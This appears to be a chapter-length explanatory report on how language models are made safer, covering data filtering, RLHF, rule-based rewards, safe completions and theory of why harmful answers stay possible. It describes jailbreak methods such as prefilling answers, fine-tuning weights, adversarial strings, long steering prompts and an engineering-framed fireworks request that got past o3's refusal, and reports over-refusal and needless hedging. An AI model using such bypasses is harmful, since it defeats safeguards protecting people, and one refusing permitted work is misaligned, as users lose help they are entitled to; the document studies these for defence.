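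Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts, and combining it with filtering protected against several attacks better than either method alone. But no combination protected a model when the researchers both retrained it and gave it the abstract.

The researchers also had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the biology documents with false information, and mixed these versions into the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary in the false text helped the models guess the right answers.

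These tests all used factual questions and fairly small models that had no training as chatbots. Planning a laboratory procedure or correcting a failed one takes more than facts, and the tests do not measure how far filtering would hinder a larger model at that work.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing 8% of all documents to catch a much smaller amount of dangerous text is wasteful, but a filter that removes only documents devoted to a subject can miss relevant passages in other documents. Even short passages can teach a model. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, learned some basic French from short quotations in the English documents it was trained on.

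In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their classifier marks the unwanted tokens in each document. The training program can leave these tokens as context but drop the penalty for failing to predict them, so that the model gets no direct practice at producing them. It can also replace them with a placeholder, which redacts a whole subject in the way that other developers redact addresses.

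Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical ability while keeping ability in biology. Using models with 521 million parameters, they removed between 3% and 50% of the training tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

To compare the methods at different model sizes, they measured how many times more computation a filtered model needed in training than an unfiltered one to reach the same loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold when placeholders replaced the tokens.

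That factor looks large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If every doubling of computation cut the loss by 3.4%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to one about 19% higher. The difference also matters in practice. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in other subjects. On health questions like those people type into search engines, token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect.

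The slowdown also grew with model size. If that trend continues, filtering would work better in commercial models than in these experiments, though the largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger than any Rathi and Radford trained.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

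Moonshot noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as post-training went on. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot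 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But further training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from getting better at programming in general, since programming and security skills overlap.

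The result is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but Moonshot had a harder problem. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training and tested for facts that come from a narrow set of documents. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, which could already exploit a third of the flaws, and filtered only the data for the later stages of training. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so success depended less on remembered facts. Earlier and broader filtering might have achieved more, but it might also have weakened the model's programming ability.

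Moonshot also argues that an open model with security skills helps defenders, especially organisations with old software that nobody has checked. Its stated standard is that K3.1 Pro should remain behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It does not try to make the model harmless.

### Whether models need examples of bad behaviour

Abuse does not require special knowledge, unlike virology and medicine, which consist largely of facts that a model must get from somewhere. A model that can describe people and write fluent English has most of what it needs to insult someone, and removing insults from its training data may not change that. Two papers from 2025 argue that some exposure to bad text makes a model easier to control.

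*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a message board known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 20%, the models' output became more toxic. The researchers then steered the models with inference-time intervention, which finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts those numbers toward the harmless side while the model is writing.

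With strong enough steering, the result reversed, and toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxicity increased again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean text. Instructions in the prompt also reduced toxicity more in the model trained with 10% toxic data than in the model trained only on clean text. The researchers think a model that has seen many examples of abuse represents it more distinctly from other things, so steering can suppress it without disturbing much else.

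The benefit depends on the steering. Without it, the model trained on 4chan text is worse than the one trained on clean data, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the steering out. Adding toxic data is therefore reasonable for a company that runs its own model, but risky for one that publishes the weights.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes changing harmful documents instead of simply dropping them. A classifier scores the training text for safety, and a language model rewrites unsafe passages so that they discuss the subject responsibly. Other harmful material becomes dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, or lessons on why something is wrong. The researchers also insert a tag into the harmful passages that remain. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and avoids those likely to lead to the tag. Together these measures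 cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks, but this result does not show how much filtering contributed.

Both papers found that, after safety training, models pretrained on filtered data were sometimes less robust to certain adversarial prompts than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Both suggest that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like before safety training can teach it to avoid that behaviour.

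O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than the unfiltered ones. Prompts that began with several examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted also succeeded against the models. To reconcile such findings with their own success, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that exposure to bad data may help with tendencies that need no precise knowledge, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. It should not be necessary for specialised facts, which come from a small part of the training data and which a model cannot easily work out.

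Rathi and Radford's results support the second half of this proposal. They trained models to refuse medical questions, and the models that had lost medical knowledge through token filtering learned to refuse better than the unfiltered model. So a model can learn to turn down questions about a subject without knowing much about it. The first half has less direct support. The experiments on toxicity and on biology used different models, filters and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation. Their explanation does fit what researchers found with image generators, where filtering worked well against recognisable objects but poorly against violent scenes made up of ordinary things.

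### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Even specialised knowledge can survive filtering if the model can derive it from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* using an artificial world of invented drugs, where they could control every fact in the training data. The model might train on "drug B leads to heart failure", which counts as harmless because patients need to know about side effects. Naming drug B when asked which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful, because the answer could help a poisoner.

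The researchers removed every harmful sentence of this second form and trained a small model on the rest. The data still contained the side effects, along with safe facts stated in both directions, such as "drug A lowers blood pressure" and "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A". After post-training, the model refused direct harmful requests. But when the researchers wrote the first word of the answer and let the model continue, it gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time. When they instead trained it further on harmless data, the rate was 43.2%. The model had evidently learned from the safe examples how to reverse a fact, and could do the same with dangerous facts.

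Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings worked worse than deleting them, with rates of 43% and 62%. Deleting every mention of an unsafe effect brought both rates close to zero, but the share of safe questions that the model answered correctly fell from 73% to 54%. *Deep Ignorance* avoided such a loss because the topics it filtered made up a small part of a very large collection. In this invented world, dangerous effects were a large part of the material, as side effects of drugs are in real medicine.

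Li and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, leaves the facts in the training data and adds judgements about them. A program divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier rates each segment. The program inserts the verdict after the segment, either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. It also adds an end-of-text marker after each "Unsafe" verdict. Learning to predict the next token in these documents teaches the model to write a verdict on its own text every few sentences and to stop if the verdict is "Unsafe". Supervised fine-tuning then uses answers in the same format.

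In the artificial world, the researchers added these reflections to the same data they used for filtering. The attack that supplies the start of the answer then succeeded 7.6% of the time, and the attack that uses further training succeeded 2.2% of the time. The model answered 75% of safe questions correctly, so the protection did not make it less useful.

The researchers also tested the method on real text, training models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared it with ordinary pretraining followed by safety training. Both models refused nearly all direct harmful requests. The model with reflections was more resistant when the researchers supplied the start of an answer, added computer-generated strings designed to defeat refusals, or trained the model further on harmless or harmful data. It also resisted the first two attacks better than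 SafeLM, the public model from *Safety Pretraining*. A different team trained SafeLM, so some of that difference may come from the data or the training rather than the reflections.

Unlike filtering, this method leaves the harmful capability in the model and relies on the model to interrupt itself. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's services. Someone with the weights could prevent the model from writing its verdicts, or ignore the signal to stop. If the classifier that supplied the verdicts during training consistently labelled a kind of harm "Safe", that harm would probably also pass the model's own check.

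## How human ratings trained ChatGPT

A base model does not reliably answer people, however carefully its developer filters the training data. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, by paying people to write and rate answers. InstructGPT's training is the published method closest to the one behind the first ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, people write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then rank answers that the model has written, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that the second gives its answers high scores.

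### Written answers and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that covered how well they recognised sensitive content. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, where a notice told them the company might train on their data. For the first version, the contractors had to write the prompts themselves, because people rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions.

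The first dataset paired about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, and GPT-3 trained on them with the same next-token penalty as in pretraining. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, since each answer pairs with every other. A third set of 31,000 prompts had no human answers or rankings, and the model answered these during reinforcement learning.

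According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, the two stages of further training together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Turning rankings into a score

The reward model is the model that learns to predict the rankings. OpenAI made it from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by replacing the last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. A difference between two scores translates into a probability that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other:

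P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that the labeller prefers A. The loss is again −log p, where p is the probability given to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70, and training shifts the scores towards B by much more than it would have shifted them towards A.

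The reward model's prediction of which answer a labeller will prefer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. A comparison can therefore train the model to score A above B, but it doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Because the zero point was arbitrary, OpenAI shifted the scale so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

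In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted labellers' choices 72% of the time when the models had trained on those labellers' rankings, and 70% of the time when they had not. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Training the chatbot on the score

In the last stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot's weights in small steps, so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

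r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, which OpenAI set to 0.02. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely as before, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.09, much smaller than the difference of 1.5 in the example above.

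The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. It was trained on answers much like those of the starting model, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Without a penalty, training can produce strange answers that score highly but that no labeller would like. The penalty also limits what training can remove, because in the exact solution of this objective every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability.

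Training on ratings alone made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Raising β to 100 times its usual value did not fully fix this, but adding a term that mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning mostly did. In the longer version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues warn that adding this text may also make some undesirable behaviour more likely, if the text contains it.

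### What the ratings changed in InstructGPT

The results are from 2022 and are weak evidence of how current models behave. They are still useful because OpenAI could compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 before anyone had added other safety training.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

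The results for toxicity depended on what the user asked for. The researchers gave the models 5,000 openings of sentences, many of them already offensive, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic rater of rude or disrespectful text. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the largest models, where higher means more toxic:

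| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained only on written answers | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3 when given no instruction. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, according to Ouyang and colleagues. When asked to be offensive, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model trained only on written answers did not show this increase, so reinforcement learning seems to have caused it.

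This is because OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data. It reversed that order for the final evaluation. Under the training instructions, following a request for abusive text counts as helpful, and OpenAI left training the model to refuse such requests for later work. It had also asked labellers at first to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to guess too much about how customers would use the text.

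InstructGPT was not clearly less biased than GPT-3. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and an unbiased model should give both the same probability. When InstructGPT was told to be respectful, it favoured one sentence over the other more strongly, which counts as more bias on this measure.

OpenAI told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this had the side effect of teaching InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

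### Written rules as an extra reward

Later models had to refuse some requests, and ratings did not reliably teach them which ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that after RLHF, the company's models could still give advice on committing crimes but also refused innocent requests. It attributes some of these errors to unclear instructions to labellers. An early version of GPT-4 began to outline how to make a bomb, but declined to tell a user where to buy cheap cigarettes.

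Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some labellers, whose instructions left a gap, favoured answers that gave people who mentioned self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline. That number would not help users elsewhere. To correct this kind of preference, a developer has to relabel data or collect more.

For GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward based on written rules. A copy of GPT-4 read each answer along with a rubric and sorted it into one of a few classes, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive or rambling refusal, an answer with forbidden content, or a safe answer. The training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful prompts and for answering prompts known to be safe.

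GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice and self-harm, 29% more often. In a toxicity test, 0.73% of its continuations were toxic, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures do not isolate the effect of the rules, because GPT-4 was a more capable model and its safety training also drew on the work of more than 50 outside experts who had tried to make it misbehave.

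Mu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, ran a more controlled test of a refined version. They broke a policy into short yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of the estimates joins the ordinary reward:

total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

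Each φ is one of these estimates, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. The researchers set the weights using artificial answers whose correct order they already knew. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal should rank above a judgmental one, and both should rank above compliance. People labelled only 518 answers, which helped the researchers word the grader's instructions. The grader had to be large, because the smallest one judged the statements correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest.

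Mu and colleagues compared methods using an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and a model trained with human safety ratings scored 91.7. The model trained with human ratings did worse than the one with no safety training because it refused too much. If it had been perfectly safe, a score of 91.7 would put its usefulness at about 85%. The model trained with rules was roughly as safe and made far fewer needless refusals. But it scored just 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only model, so most of its advantage over the model trained with human ratings came from avoiding over-refusal.

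Rule-based rewards are one form of AI feedback, in which a language model does some of the judging that people did for InstructGPT. The best-known form is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A language model compares pairs of answers using general written principles, and its choices train the reward model. The method is attractive partly because it is cheap. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that ranking answers this way costs a tenth as much as paying people. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the judging model. Their own rules are more exact, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

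### Reasoning about a written policy

With rule-based rewards, the grader applies the policy, and the chatbot learns about it only through the grader's scores. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made possible a more direct method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI used it for o1 and o3, which preceded GPT-5.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training works. The developer takes a prompt on a sensitive subject, adds the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it, and has a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers. The developer then trains the chatbot on the remaining examples, with the policy taken out of the prompts. The chatbot has to learn the policy's rules and when they apply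 in order to reproduce the reasoning. Reinforcement learning comes after this stage.

Their results don't isolate the effect of this step, because o3, the older model in their main comparison, had already gone through it. They do show where it fell short. One prompt, worded like an engineering exercise, asked o3 to calculate the electrical set-up for igniting a small fireworks charge from a distance, and o3 gave the full specification. A second prompt asked for the same information but opened with "Tell me how to", and o3 reasoned that its policy forbade the request and refused. The model had learned to consult the policy, but used it to judge what kind of person was asking.

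### Rewarding safe and useful answers

Yuan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, concluded that training should focus more on the answer and less on the apparent intent of the request. GPT-5 was the first model trained with their method, called safe completions. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer fully, give general information without operational detail, or decline with a reason and a safer suggestion.

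The reinforcement learning stage scores every answer twice. The safety score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for none, and the helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering something useful instead. The reward is

reward = h × s

If a full answer to a request would seriously break the policy, its s is 0 and so is its reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have an h of 0.1 and a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with good alternatives might have 0.6 for both. Older training, which rewarded the correct choice between complying and refusing, would have counted both refusals as correct.

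Multiplying h and s also lets helpfulness make up for a small violation. An answer with an h of 0.9 and an s of 0.8 earns 0.72, more than the fully safe refusal. The method should therefore be strict about serious harm and more forgiving of borderline answers.

OpenAI accordingly changed the test in its policy on crime from whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a detailed method. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

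To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, changing only the safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use that touched on crime, sex, hate or private information. On dual-use requests, where the purpose is unclear, the version trained with safe completions gave safer answers than the one trained to refuse. On plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests, the two were about equally safe. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests for help with crime, but the researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, as one would expect from the reward.

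Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that gain could come from politer and more informative refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2. The gains on harmless and dual-use requests were small but statistically significant.

People who compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they called clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completion. The differences were larger between the released models. 90% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, were rated safe, compared with 85%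 from o3, and GPT-5 Thinking had half the share of clearly unsafe answers. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

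OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster model, gpt-5-main, handled requests for help with crime better than GPT-4o, which it replaced, and OpenAI credits safe completions for this. The new model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual material to be of low severity. Crime is the area where a model can most often give general information and leave out the dangerous part, while it is harder to think of a useful partial answer to a request for a threat.

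Yuan and colleagues report only the helpfulness scores, not an over-refusal rate. By contrast, an outside test suggests that GPT-5 refused more than GPT-4o. On 166 prompts from categories that usually draw refusals, the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 11.34 and GPT-4o 17.67, where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. The result is hard to interpret because many of these prompts may deserve a refusal, and a grader may count an answer as a refusal when it leaves out the dangerous details but helps with the rest.

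Other developers have taken a similar approach. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that both follow its policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a way to add these to a refusal while keeping the refusal.

### Whose preferences the ratings express

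The "human preferences" that InstructGPT's developers sometimes speak of came from roughly 40 labellers, 19 of whom answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Among the respondents, the largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the labellers were not free to express whatever they preferred. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and these customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's employees.

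To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the data seldom shows where people disagree. The reward model's formula also hides disagreement. If labellers choose answer A 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.4, whether every labeller leaned slightly towards A or six in ten strongly preferred it and the other four strongly objected. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards A for all its users.

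Ouyang and colleagues checked whether other people shared the labellers' tastes. A separate group, whose ratings weren't used in training, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. But both groups came from the same two companies, so the check shows little about the wider public.

Developers commonly ask for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but leave those words undefined. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues regard this as a failure to take responsibility for an ethical choice. They quote an early Anthropic paper whose researchers "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They add that feedback training may reduce hate speech in Western settings but do much less where developers spend less on the training.

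Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that no single system can suit everyone's preferences at once. They suggest building models that different groups could adapt to their own values, and giving more weight to labellers from a minority when an answer mainly affects that minority.

Developers have since responded by writing down more of their choices. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has placed it in the public domain. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said it wanted the default behaviour to reflect a wide range of users' values, users to be able to customise that behaviour, and the public to have input on the limits.

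Written rules are an improvement on undefined words because people can read them and argue with them. But OpenAI still writes the specification, and the detailed content policy that its graders apply in training is internal. There is some evidence that outsiders broadly agree with the results, since the people who rated GPT-5's answers had not seen the policy and still called 90% of the answers safe. However, these raters were recruited for their record on professional work, not to represent ChatGPT's users.

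### Labels that confuse safer with safe

The three aims also conflict. The most helpful response to a harmful request is harmful, and a model that avoids all harm may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. To put answers in a single order, a labeller must trade one aim against another, and the ranking does not record how they did so.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed how far this can distort a dataset. They examined 92,840 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two public collections that researchers often use for safety training. One answer in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each answer was safe.

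In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one HH-RLHF pair about a request for a senator's home address, the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Only 11.8% of all the pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

Most of these labels probably reflect how the datasets define them, not careless labelling. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two answers, and both may be dangerous. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful. Developers therefore make a mistake if they treat either label as a judgement of whether an answer is safe. The pairwise formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so a reward model trained on two harmful answers learns which is better but not that both are unacceptable. Rule-based rewards and the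 safety score in safe completions avoid this problem because they measure each answer against a policy.

The exact percentages depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. On 200 answers from the researchers' other tests, its labels matched people's 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 mismatches it had labelled a harmful answer safe. If it made the same kind of mistake here, the share of chosen answers that are unsafe is even higher, and the share of rejected answers that are safe is somewhat lower. OpenAI collects its own ratings, so these figures don't measure errors in ChatGPT's training data.

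Of the 10,931 pairs that passed, Kumar and colleagues used about 7,400 for training and held back others for testing. They used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot's probabilities to favour the chosen answer. They began with three open-weight models whose ability to refuse had been removed by others. On three sets of harmful requests, these models gave harmful answers about 85% of the time on average. After training, they did so 23.5% of the time, and refused at most 1.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. When the researchers instead ordered the pairs from easy to hard and trained in stages, the rate of harmful answers fell to 9.9%.

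Even with clean labels, the models still gave harmful answers after ordinary training to 16.5% of requests in the well-covered categories of harm. The rate was 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, such as malware and fraud.

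## Why rewarding good answers leaves bad ones possible

RLHF would leave harmful answers possible even if every label were correct and every reward well chosen, because its training objective lowers their probability but not to zero. In practice, they also remain possible because reinforcement learning trains the model only on answers it produces during training.

### What ideal training would do

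RLHF tries to raise the reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, with π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained one, that is the average of

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the exact solution. They define a new set of probabilities,

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective leaves

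β log Z − β log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second logarithm, averaged over the trained model's answers, is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the best possible π is π*.

Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the total. Let g be the amount by which a good answer's reward exceeds a bad one's. Dividing the formula for the bad answer by the formula for the good one gives

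π*(bad) / π*(good) = π₀(bad) / π₀(good) × e^(−g/β)

The odds of the bad answer shrink by a fixed factor, and no finite gap makes that factor zero.

Suppose every answer to a prompt is either good or bad, the reward gap between them is 4, and β is 1. A gap of 4 corresponds to a predicted 98% chance that labellers prefer the good answer. Training then multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^−4, or about 1/55. If the starting model gave a bad answer 1% of the time, the odds fall from 1:99 to about 1:5,400, and the probability falls to about 0.02%. But if the wording of the prompt made a bad answer 90% likely before training, the odds fall from 9:1 to about 1:6, and the probability is still 14%. A user who tried such a prompt five times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one bad answer.

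*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this formula is Bayes' rule in another form. The starting model is the prior belief, and the reward is the evidence. Evidence of limited strength can make a hypothesis very unlikely but cannot rule it out. The formula also leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rated bad answers unchanged, so training against both makes them rarer without making either less detailed.

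### Where real training differs

Setting β = 1 makes the arithmetic easy, but OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, a gap of 4 would divide the odds of a bad answer by e^200, a number with 87 digits. Even at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it would divide them by more than 10^17. If real training reached the ideal solution with such a gap on every prompt, users would never see a bad answer. The failures they see must therefore come mostly from real training falling short of the ideal.

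The derivation assumes exact optimisation, in which training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. Real training adjusts one set of weights using a limited number of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and engineers stop it long before it reaches an optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. When engineers stop training may therefore matter more than β.

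The example also used the same reward gap for every prompt. A reward model learns from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, and it may give similar scores to a good and a bad answer to a disguised request. If the gap for that prompt is zero, the factor is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. An adversarial prompt can therefore raise the original odds of a bad answer and also exploit a small reward gap, so that training lowers those odds less.

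An infinite penalty would remove a bad answer altogether, at least in the formula, but real rewards have limits. In OpenAI's safe-completion training, for instance, rewards run from 0 to 1, so the rewards for a good answer and a bad one can differ by at most 1. Even an infinite penalty would remove only the bad answers that the grader recognised.

### How a prompt can outweigh training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask how much a prompt can do against a model whose bad behaviour is already very rare. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊):

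P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

The mixture is easiest to picture as a model that has learned from both abusive and courteous websites. The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed anything, and safety training makes it small. Once there is a prompt s, Bayes' rule changes the weights, and the odds that the ill-behaved component writes the next sentence become

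α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The ill-behaved component gains weight if it is much more likely than the other to produce the prompt. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by at least some amount d on average. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of that component grow by a factor of at least about e^(nd). Since α is fixed, a long enough prompt can overcome it.

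Their main theorem gives a sufficient length, in sentences:

n = (1/d) × ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour, scored from −1 to +1, must come to that of the ill-behaved component. For the Llama family of open-weight models, the researchers estimated that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and d between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, d is 5 and ε is 0.1, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and five sentences from the user are enough to bring the model's average behaviour within 0.1 of the component's. If further training made the component a thousand times rarer, the user would need only one or two more sentences.

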